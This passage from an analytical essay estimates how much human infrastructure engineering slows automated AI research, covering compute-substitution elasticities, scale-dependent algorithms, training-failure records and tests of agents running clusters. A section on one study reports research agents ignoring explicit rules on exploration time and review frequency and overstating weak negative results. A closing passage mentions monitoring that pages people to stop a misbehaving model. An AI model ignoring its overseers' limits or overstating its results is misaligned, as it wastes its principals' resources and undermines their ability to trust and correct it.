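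Run time is the more serious problem for large experiments. If the thought experiment is taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years training a model on 50,000 chips. In calendar time, the same run would have to finish in a tenth of a year and would need 2.5 million chips working together. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference and any trouble SlowCorp would have dividing its work among so many chips. Another reader couldn't set these difficulties aside and found they were the main reason SlowCorp seemed so slow. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of fast thinking than about how soon a large run can finish.

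SlowCorp's infrastructure engineers are slow too, like those at the slow company in the debate over Newman's post, so comparing it with AutomatedCorp doesn't isolate the effect of infrastructure engineering. If people still ran the clusters at AutomatedCorp, its AI researchers would wait five months of their own time for a three-day launch. They could do other work meanwhile, but its usefulness would depend on how much they could learn without large runs.

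## How much does AI progress depend on large experiments?

Nobody has measured well how much AI progress depends on large experiments. The main direct estimate supports opposite conclusions depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and work published in 2026 has not settled which conclusion is right. If researchers can learn nearly everything they need from single machines, people could keep running the big clusters by hand without slowing AI research much.

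People on both sides use "small" loosely, so the table gives some specific sizes. It starts from the 5 × 10^25 operations of the largest known run when Epoch AI set *GATE*'s defaults. It assumes H100 chips working at 30% of their theoretical maximum, the level Hugging Face reached with SmolLM3.

| Share of the largest run's compute | Operations | What the experiment takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 chips for 19 days |
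| 0.1% | 5 × 10^22 | 100 chips for 19 days |
| 0.003% | 1.5 × 10^21 | One node of eight chips for a week |

An experiment can therefore be a thousand times smaller than the largest run and still need someone to spread it over a dozen nodes and keep it running for weeks.

### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

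Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to wages. If chips and people are poor replacements for each other, a company needs them in fairly fixed proportions, so it buys only a few more chips per person and spends a shrinking share of its budget on them. If they are good replacements, it buys so many more chips that their share of the budget grows.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. When computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company ends up with 10^σ times as much compute per person. The elasticity is related to the CES function's parameter ρ by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

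With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58. A tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would then raise compute per employee about 380-fold. In this version, adding research labour could speed up progress without limit.

Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × K/T

K is research compute, T is the compute used to train the company's models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If K equals T, the company has enough research compute for one full-size experiment. But if results from experiments a thousandth of that size reliably apply at full size, it can run a thousand useful experiments, and x is 1,000.

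The elasticity in this version is −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The two versions disagree because they treat the price of an experiment differently. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant price is that of raw compute, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, but if it is that of a near-frontier experiment, they were paying more for something they could not replace.

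Whitfill and Wu then work out when a software intelligence explosion is possible. In the notation of the AI Futures Model, their equation is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × F^λ

where F is the CES combination of compute and labour, and the exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for the inefficiency of working in parallel. S is again software efficiency, and β the growing difficulty of improving it. The conditions in the table assume that AI can do all the research labour.

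| Elasticity | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − a)λ greater than β, where a is the weight of compute |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that improvements get easier to find as software gets better |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible because, if it held, progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. The middle condition is also demanding. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill estimate that λ/β is about 1 and that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Multiplying λ/β by the remaining third gives about a third, well below the threshold of 1. This assumes software efficiency triples each year. Ho's later best guess, in a post for Epoch AI, is a tenfold gain each year, which raises the result to about 0.7 by the same arithmetic. Davidson disagrees and thinks the middle condition probably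 holds.

### How far to trust the estimates

The near-frontier result is based on very little information. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

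The second version adjusts for training compute. Under the one-third assumption, this also holds research compute constant, so only the number of employees can vary. The −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies' headcounts hardly changed with the relative price of labour. This is weak evidence about whether researchers can do without large experiments.

The ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That puts the ratio of experiments to training at nine to one rather than one to three, although the two sources may define training differently. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's work calculated that their method values OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million,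 when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024. Such an error would affect the elasticity if it varied with prices, but not if it were constant.

The wage and headcount data also have limitations. Company accounts gave wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's early years, but most of the remaining figures came from job advertisements and salary websites. The headcounts mix researchers with sales and operations staff. They also include infrastructure engineers, so even a reliable finding that labour and large experiments are complements would not show which kind of labour the experiments need.

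Whitfill and Wu checked their results in several ways:

| Check | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

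They call the results qualitatively similar in every case, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, and is too close to 1 to rule out either. The near-frontier estimates stay low throughout, although they all assume a fixed ratio or something like it. After allowing for errors in the data, the top of the 95% range for the main near-frontier estimate is an elasticity of about 0.7, or a rho of about −0.4.

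Both versions also assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of chips and people. Another reader doubted this, guessing that Anthropic spends more on chips than on researchers but would gain much more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips. If companies cannot hire good people fast enough at any price, their spending is weaker evidence of what research needs.

Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the near-frontier version when they first published the results. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adjusting for training compute should not have changed the answer. But they also noted that when both versions are wrong, an adjustment can make the error worse. Their paper does not choose between the two.

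### How fast could research go with today's chips?

Before these estimates existed, the case for a strong compute bottleneck relied on studies of other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson replied in a research note for Forethought that examines the maximum speed each value of rho implies. The table gives those maximum speeds and the speeds the same formula gives for 10 or 1,000 times as much research labour. Compute is held fixed, and labour and compute have equal weights.

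| Rho | Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He argues that trillions of superintelligent researchers could get far more out of the same chips, while a washing-machine factory offers few similar opportunities. He therefore puts rho between −0.2 and 0, which includes the AI Futures Model's value. This estimate rests mostly on his judgement of what such researchers could achieve, so it will not persuade anyone who already expects a low ceiling.

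His objections to borrowing estimates from manufacturing are stronger. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies usually measure effects within a year or so, before firms have reorganised around the new mix of inputs. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. When Lifland and Kokotajlo polled eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

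Davidson also argues against holding compute fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Whitfill later accepted that this makes an explosion easier in the raw-compute version. In the near-frontier version, the gain cancels out because the same algorithms also raise the effective size of the frontier run that experiments have to keep up with. A company could avoid this for a while by training models of a fixed capability with less and less compute.

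Davidson argues from history against the claim that AI progress requires experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Over the previous decade, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size were possible. Progress in algorithms did not slow, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

This argument is weak where it relies on worldwide totals, which may not describe any one company. For example, if a company's training budget rises from $1 million to $100 million per model, it can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each using 0.1% of the larger model's compute. Davidson thought that leading companies' training runs had grown faster than their total compute, but he was not confident. If OpenAI spent only a tenth of its 2024 compute on final training runs, near-frontier experiments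 had not become especially scarce there.

Another objection to low values of rho is that compute available for experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold since 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If compute were a poor substitute for labour, labour should now be so scarce that adding researchers would speed up progress enormously, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Davidson found this a convincing argument against a low rho for raw compute. It is less convincing for near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

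### Do the best ideas need large runs?

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the benefits of the most valuable algorithmic advances appear only with a lot of compute. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed published improvements to language models and divided them into compute-independent advances, which help models of every size, and compute-dependent advances, which do little or nothing for small models but help large ones a great deal.

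The team then tested some of them on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, measuring how much extra compute the model would have needed to reach the same loss without each change. Three compute-independent advances together were worth a factor of 3.5. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind the post, reports that the compute-dependent changes at best made no difference to the small model and at worst slightly harmed it. The team credits the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

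The experiment supports a much weaker claim than this. A critic pointed out that the team tested only one compute-dependent advance, multi-query attention. It is meant to save memory when a finished model generates text, so there was no reason to expect it to reduce training loss, which is what the team measured. Researchers can also easily calculate how much memory it would save in a large model without training one.

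The same critic noted that the original papers on three of the biggest advances, the transformer, multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), all reported runs of around 10^19 operations. One H100 could do that many in less than a day, and the largest run in the table above used about five million times as many. Bigger experiments may have contributed to the versions in use today. Large single advances are probably also the easiest to spot early, so smaller ones may be harder to find with runs of this size. But these three cases show that an idea that is most valuable at large scale can be discovered without a large experiment.

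*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides more careful evidence by comparing how older and newer designs improve with compute. According to Epoch AI's description of the results, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000. The paper warns that such advances may look modest in small runs, so researchers may need substantial compute to recognise them.

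However, the transformer's growing advantage was already visible in runs that a modern chip could finish in minutes. A researcher could have seen the gap widening by comparing several tiny runs instead of relying on one. But it is easier to know what to compare in hindsight, and going from the paper's largest experiments to 10^23 operations is a long extrapolation. OpenAI also predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less. That shows a company can extrapolate an established method, which is probably easier than judging a new one.

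Small experiments can also mislead researchers. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company that tested only on single nodes would discover these failures during its final training run, when they are most expensive. It might also reject methods that work only on stronger models, such as reasoning training, which would probably have seemed useless on a model as weak as GPT-2.

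Scale-dependent advances cause another problem even after researchers find them. If past gains came largely from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale, software progress will slow when companies stop adding chips, however clever their researchers are. More infrastructure engineers would not help much. The slowdown might be smaller than history suggests, because researchers may have favoured ideas that improve with scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that they may have done so because they expected more compute. Ho also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress, and data improvements may depend less on scale.

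Ho concludes that compute bottlenecks are probably strong, while Davidson concludes that they may not matter much until late in an intelligence explosion. Their forecasts overlap, though. Ho puts about a 15% chance on five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, and Davidson puts 10% to 40% on much the same outcome.

### Asking researchers, and testing them

Another approach is to ask researchers how fast they would progress with a different amount of compute. The adjusted polls behind AI 2027 suggest that with a tenth of the experiment compute, research would go at about 40% of its normal pace. If the same relationship holds for increases, ten times the compute would make research about 2.5 times as fast.

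This is hard to reconcile with the strictest near-frontier view. If labour and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements, losing nine-tenths of the experiments would leave only a tenth of the research effort. With a rho of −0.2 and equal weights, about 28% would remain. The researchers presumably expected to adapt by running smaller experiments and choosing them better. But the polls were small and informal, and few of the researchers have probably worked with a tenth of their usual compute.

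A later calculation with a modified AI Futures Model found a larger effect. Cutting all of a company's research and training compute to a tenth, including the chips that run AI researchers and train new models, made progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The model's estimate of how progress depends on experiment compute also comes from polling researchers, so the calculation isn't independent evidence.

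A shortage of infrastructure engineers should do less damage than either cut, because it would stop large experiments but leave the chips available for small ones.

Ho and Whitfill want to replace guesses like these with experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much innovation each group produces. They also suggest testing systematically whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Tests at frontier scale would be difficult to run because they need a frontier company's chips.

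Whitfill and Wu co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which describes the pair's earlier estimate as inconclusive. The paper suggests that companies randomise both staff and compute, or use AI agents in place of the staff to save money. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

None of these proposals would isolate the effect of infrastructure work, because they vary total compute and not the size of runs. A more direct test would give two groups of researchers equal compute but limit one to single-node experiments. If that group's ideas worked just as well in the next full-scale model, a human bottleneck on large experiments would do little to slow AI progress.

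Other papers from 2026 mostly do not resolve this uncertainty. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. It says the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a central elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The upper limit of 0.83 is equivalent to a rho of −0.2, which is the lower limit of Davidson's preferred range. These figures come mainly from models of the wider economy, so they are not a new measurement of AI research.

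### When infrastructure engineers become scarce

If Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate is right, a shortage of infrastructure engineers matters little for research. AI researchers could replace many large experiments with careful analysis and single-node tests, though people would still have to look after the final training runs. Davidson's view has similar implications, because he expects companies to pursue whichever route to better AI is least constrained. If a shortage of engineers delayed large runs, AI researchers could work on prompting, training data or methods that they can test with little compute.

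If progress requires near-frontier experiments, the supply of chips limits research more than engineers' time does. Engineers are still valuable, because losing a tenth of chip time to faults means up to a tenth fewer experiments. But even if AI did all the infrastructure work, it would not speed up research very much, so keeping people in charge would reduce the speedup by less.

Engineers are most likely to be the constraint if the important experiments are medium-sized. In a reply to Davidson, Josephson argues that leading companies may not need constant frontier-scale tests, because experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably large enough to identify the advances that depend on compute. These smaller runs still need people to set them up and keep them running.

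Suppose a company spends nine times as much compute on experiments as on its final training run. It could run 900 experiments at 1% of the final run's size, or 9,000 at 0.1%. If each took an engineer three days to launch and debug, the larger experiments would need about 12 engineers for a year and the smaller ones about 120. Smaller runs are easier to launch, but each would have to take a tenth as much engineer time for the total workload to stay the same.

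Running smaller experiments, one of the main ways for AI researchers to get around a shortage of chips, could therefore make a shortage of engineers worse. Replacing each 1,000-chip experiment with ten 100-chip experiments produces more results from the same hardware but requires ten times as many launches. Engineers' workload falls again only when the experiments are small enough to fit on one node.

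## How large is the human infrastructure share, and how fast is it shrinking?

Infrastructure engineering that people still have to do probably makes up about 5% of research work at a leading AI company in late 2026, though any figure from 1% to 15% is defensible. No company seems to have published a measurement, so the estimate combines interviews, failure records and tests of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) with a good deal of guesswork. It doesn't include the time that experiments spend waiting for this work, which is probably larger.

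### Who does the work, and for how many hours

Owen's 2024 interviews with eight AI researchers are still the closest thing to a study of how AI researchers spend their time. Only two of the eight described running experiments as a substantial job in itself. One of them tracked training jobs by hand in a spreadsheet and had to consult the scheduler's documentation to submit them.

All eight interviewees said that engineering and debugging took a lot of time, and Owen divided the engineering into two kinds. Prototype engineering produces the first working version of an experiment, as simply as possible. Performance engineering reworks an established system so that it runs faster, uses less memory or works at large scale. Much of this second kind is infrastructure engineering. Owen also judged from the interviews how hard each kind of work would be to automate.

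| Work | Owen's judgement in 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype engineering | Easier | Coding assistants were likely to keep improving |
| Debugging | Easier | Fixes are easier to check, and even simple ones save time |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Often repetitive, though it may need high reliability |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability |
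| Organising distributed training | Unclear | Training data leaves out many of the details |
| Choosing research directions | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Analysing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning in new situations |

On this ranking, infrastructure work is level with or somewhat behind ordinary coding, but ahead of research judgement. The middle rows are also the least tested. Two interviewees stressed the importance of organising distributed training, but nobody suggested a concrete way to test an AI on it.

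If the two interviewed researchers who ran large experiments spent 20% to 60% of their time on infrastructure, and the other six spent none, the average for all eight would be roughly 5% to 15%. These time shares are invented, and the group did not resemble the staff of a leading company. Only three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs, and two were graduate students.

Estimating the share properly requires a full list of research tasks and the hours each one takes. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) supplies the list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET's own entry for computer researchers is too vague to track automation. The "Run" category in Epoch AI's list covers monitoring runs, keeping large clusters healthy and well used, and keeping the service to users reliable.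 Only the first two are infrastructure engineering for research.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. It calls the ratings quite subjective, and they can't be converted directly into a human share because they don't measure hours. At a rating of 4, AI completes most of the task, but a person still supervises, corrects and approves. That oversight might take a few minutes a day for a small experiment, or require somebody on call all night for a large one.

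A company could collect the missing data on hours without much difficulty. Epoch AI suggests surveying researchers about how much AI helps with each task, or sorting a company's internal AI usage logs by task. Adding a survey question about how long each task takes would give the human infrastructure share almost directly.

Job postings are a poor substitute for staffing data, because they show whom a company wants to hire rather than who already works there, and because infrastructure roles often serve several products at once. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026 and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%.

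### Faults that software already handles

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports how often people had to step in during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, including 47 planned stops. The other 419 were unexpected, almost eight a day, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and automation handled the rest.

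By contrast, 89.9% of 428 training failures on one production platform needed somebody to analyse logs by hand, and diagnosing an escalated failure took 34.7 hours on average. These figures come from a study cited in *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Amazon's system for checking training runs.

Both findings can be true because Meta's engineers were looking after one program that they presumably knew well, while failures on a production platform can also come from its users' own code and settings. The 34.7-hour figure covers only escalated failures, so it leaves out the easy cases.

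Even long diagnoses might add up to few hours of work on a run like Llama 3's. If each of the three interventions had taken two engineers 35 hours each, the total would be 210 hours, less than the roughly 300 hours one full-time engineer works in the same period. Most infrastructure hours on a mature system therefore probably go into building the automation, preparing runs and making them faster, and far fewer into emergencies.

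The number of failures is also a poor measure of how much GPU time they waste. Wen and colleagues cite a sample of 400 program failures at Microsoft, in which failures during model evaluation were 24% of the cases but accounted for 81% of the GPU time. When a fault appears late, most of the run's GPU time has already been used. An AI that fixed three-quarters of faults could still leave people to deal with the ones that waste the most GPU time.

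Runs also need watching from beginning to end. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open-source models, describes sudden jumps in the loss throughout training. In six runs with a constant peak learning rate (which sets the size of each update), 43% to 67% of the jumps came in the first 40% of the run, so many came later. The size of the gradient was a useful warning sign only in the last ten steps before a jump. In the first phase of training the largest model, 69% of the jumps occurred in stretches that the team later discarded by returning to an earlier saved copy.

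Ten steps is probably too little warning for a person to act on, so software has to monitor the training. Deciding how far to roll back and whether to change anything before restarting is harder, because each rollback discards training the company has paid for.

Salpekar and colleagues' tool finds the faulty machine behind a hung job by recording which chips are waiting for which others and following the chain to the chips delaying the rest. If a job is slow but still running, the tool looks for chips that spend unusually little time exchanging data, because a slow chip joins each exchange last and so waits less than the others.

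Language models can take over some of the reading that such tools do not cover. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that searches huge logs for the first real error among thousands of secondary ones. It passes about 500 lines around that error to a language model, which classifies the cause as the hardware, the training framework or the user's script. For hardware faults, the model also identifies the likely component, and the system starts a repair without human help. This removes manual work for a common class of failure, but the system has to fit each fault into known categories, so people will likely still have to handle new kinds of fault.

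### What agents can do on a cluster

Amazon's system goes further by also investigating faults that produce no error message. Teams use it before training a newly released model and to trace failures. It checks each part of a training job against a trusted reference. To test whether software loads a model correctly, for example, it first fills every parameter with an invalid value, which remains in any parameter the loader skips. A coding agent chooses which checks to run, reads the results, proposes causes and tests them by rerunning a check on a smaller scale or with one setting changed.

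In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used it on 13 combinations of models and training frameworks. It found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, and traced the cause of every one. Amazon was the first to report eight of them. Finding and explaining silent faults is among the most skilled parts of infrastructure engineering, so this is strong evidence that AI can do more of the work than just read logs.

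The recommended training configurations used one to 16 nodes of eight GPUs each, or up to 128 GPUs. This is about the scale of the medium-sized experiments that would put the most pressure on engineers' time. If agents can prepare such jobs reliably, they will relieve the shortage of engineers' time where it is most likely to occur.

However, the system does not show that AI can run these jobs unaided. A person sets the task, approves the agent's plan, decides on each critical change and confirms each problem. The main checks on whole runs last only 100 steps. Rerunning a check on a few machines wouldn't reproduce a fault like Lablup's storage bottleneck, which appeared only at 60 nodes.

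Other developers are trying to hand more of the live run to agents. In *AutoRL* (2026), one agent launches a reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and four others monitor its optimisation, outputs, evaluations and efficiency. The agents discuss what they see, adjust the run, and can stop or resume it to make an approved change or recover from a failure. A researcher sets the objectives, the budget and the tools the agents may use. The design aims to reduce the need for people to watch the run continuously, the "babysitting" that one of Owen's interviewees complained about.

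AI companies also say that their models help train other models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. The paper notes that OpenAI's 81-page system card, its technical and safety report on the release, doesn't mention the claim. The claim also doesn't separate work on the cluster from choosing data or writing code.

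OpenAI used to test models on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of problems based on bottlenecks its staff had run into. It dropped the test after finding that some problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. Low scores therefore partly reflected flaws in the test and should not count as evidence that infrastructure work is especially hard for AI.

The replacement uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI still considers research debugging "not fully solved", and the score was below the level the company associates with a high capability for self-improvement.

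The fraction of bugs that AI solves probably overstates the fraction of hours it saves. Suppose, for example, that the 32 solved bugs had each taken a researcher eight hours and the other nine had each taken 24. The AI would save 54% of the hours. It might save even less on cluster faults, because OpenAI says the debugging tasks need a lot of searching but no novel infrastructure.

Two other tests cover parts of infrastructure engineering. GPT-6 Astra did well at writing fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware, a kind of performance engineering that Owen's interviewees had been unsure about. It was also better than its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model on a single GPU. OpenAI cautions that this does not demonstrate an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

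Independent evidence on large systems is less encouraging. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agents fell well short of what real debugging requires. They often settled on one explanation too early, and they examined different parts of the system from one attempt to the next, which made their results inconsistent. These were general-purpose systems, not AI training jobs, but settling on the wrong explanation would be just as harmful when thousands of chips are idle.

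*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys the published work and finds no evidence yet that language models can replace infrastructure specialists. Most systems handle a single stage, such as writing low-level code or scheduling jobs, and few researchers have tested whether the output of one stage works in the next. Saving and restoring runs, dealing with slow machines, and loading data remain largely unexplored. These tasks are central to infrastructure work; SmolLM3's first two failures, for example, involved storage and data loading.

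A gap in the literature is weak evidence that agents lack skill in this area, though, because AI companies have little reason to publish how they run their clusters. Their best internal tools may be well ahead of anything in the survey. They can also give an agent access to private logs and records of earlier repairs, which would partly make up for the lack of public examples.

### Does infrastructure work come last?

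The study by Kirgis and colleagues is the best argument that automating engineering is not enough to automate research. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI calls, and GPU credits for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the resulting papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

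The agents failed at judgement. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and rarely abandoned an approach that wasn't working. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. The team tried another model and agent framework on one of the papers and saw nearly all the same failures.

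If the same order holds on large clusters, AI will run experiments competently before it can choose good ones. People would then stop doing infrastructure work while still directing the research, so an infrastructure bottleneck would disappear before AI took over the whole process. Steve Newman, whose objection to AI 2027 started the argument over Amdahl's law, co-wrote the study.

Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that code is easier to check than the value of an experiment. That also supports this order, because a company could use checks like Amazon's to train AI on infrastructure work.

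But the engineering in this study was mostly what Owen calls prototype engineering. The agents had to get small experiments working from a virtual machine, so they never had to coordinate hundreds of chips or find one faulty server. An agent could succeed at these tasks and still be unable to help when a large run stalls.

Some of the agents' failures would also be more serious on a large cluster. Both agents misjudged how long they had and left more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent, although they could check their spending at any time. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. These failures lead to a poor paper in a small project, but an agent that misjudges time and ignores limits while controlling thousands of chips could waste more computing in a night than the whole study used.

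The two readings are compatible if AI learns ordinary coding first, infrastructure work second and research judgement third, which seems the most likely order. There is reasonably good evidence that AI's progress on large-scale infrastructure lags behind its progress on ordinary coding, but only weak evidence that it lags behind progress on research judgement.

Infrastructure work could still be a bottleneck under this order, because AI 2027's fivefold speedup begins when AI masters coding, before it matches the best researchers at choosing experiments. Even if AI learns infrastructure work well before its last skills, that work could reduce the speedup from the time AI can write nearly all the code until it can also run the clusters.

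### A range for the hours of work

The human infrastructure share is the product of two numbers. One is the share of research work that went into infrastructure engineering in 2024, before agents could do much of it. The other is the fraction of that work that people still have to do.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineering as a share of research work in 2024 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
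| Part of it that people still have to do in late 2026 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Human infrastructure share | About 1% | 5% | 15% |

The first row starts from the 5% to 15% suggested by the interviews, but raises the upper end because a leading company runs more large experiments than most of Owen's interviewees did. A share above 20% seems unlikely for research as a whole, given Hugging Face's view that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. The share could easily be that high within a single pretraining team.

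The second row is mostly guesswork. At the low end, agents do for large jobs roughly what Amazon's agents do at 16 nodes, and people mainly approve changes and handle new kinds of faults. At the high end, agents write tools and read logs, but people still launch and repair most large runs. Published tests do not rule out either case. Better evidence could easily move the middle estimate to 2% or 10%.

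All these percentages are shares of the total research work in 2024. The infrastructure share would be larger if it were measured against the hours people still work. Suppose research once took 100 hours, ten of them on infrastructure, and AI has taken over five of those ten and 60 of the other 90. People now work 35 hours and spend 14% of them on infrastructure, although the human infrastructure share is still 5%. A staff survey could therefore show infrastructure taking up a growing share of people's time while the hours they spent on it fell.

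The rate of decline is even less certain, because nobody has repeated the same measurement over time. OpenAI changed its test, and Epoch AI published its first ratings only in June 2026. If people did nearly all infrastructure work in mid-2024 and half of it in late 2026, their share halved in a little over two years. The low and high cases in the table imply halving times of just over one year and more than five years, respectively.

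The next halving could be quicker. Six of Owen's eight interviewees expected that AI would mostly assist researchers for the following five years and would not fully automate any significant task. Two years later, agents did all the engineering for two small research projects. But new clusters and chips bring unfamiliar faults, so the share may fall for months on an established cluster and rise again when the company switches to the next one.

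### A range for the hours of delay

An hour of human work can delay an experiment by ten minutes or by a whole day, but people cause little delay during a mature run. Wan and colleagues found that recovery from a failure often takes more than ten minutes at 10,000 GPUs. If each of the 463 Llama 3 stops that needed no significant manual work had taken ten minutes, together they would have used 77 of the 1,296 hours. Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so subtracting those 77 hours from the remainder leaves at most about 50 hours, or 4% of the period, for the three manual repairs and every other loss.

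Infrastructure problems are much worse on new set-ups. After several days of other repairs, a random-number bug made the SmolLM3 team lose its first trillion tokens of training, 9% of the planned 11 trillion. A company with better tools would avoid some of these problems, but it would also be working with less familiar hardware.

For a large experiment with 30 days of computing, infrastructure delays plausibly take up 5% to 30% of the time between finished code and a result. At the low end, people take a day to launch the run and half a day to repair it. At the high end, they take a week to launch it, a fault destroys three days of training, and the run sits idle for another three days until an engineer is free. A middle estimate of 15% means about five days of delay. These cases are hypothetical, and only the losses during a mature run have been measured well.

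Delays will probably shrink more slowly than human work. Suppose a run stalls at midnight, and an engineer would need a day to find the cause. An agent finds it in ten minutes, but company rules require a person to approve the restart, and that person doesn't read the message until eight in the morning. Human work has fallen from a day to a few minutes, but the run has still lost eight hours. Paying people to be on call at night would recover most of that time.

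Companies have reasons to keep such approvals even when their agents are skilled. Four of Owen's interviewees said people would have to inspect an unreliable AI's work, which could use up the time it saved. OpenAI restricts access to the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal jobs that did not meet its new safeguards. If a model appears to be misbehaving, OpenAI's monitoring system pages people who can stop the job. An agent running the clusters would need broad access to these systems, so a company might keep people involved for security long after it stopped needing them for repairs.

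## Has automating most of the code sped up frontier AI development so far?

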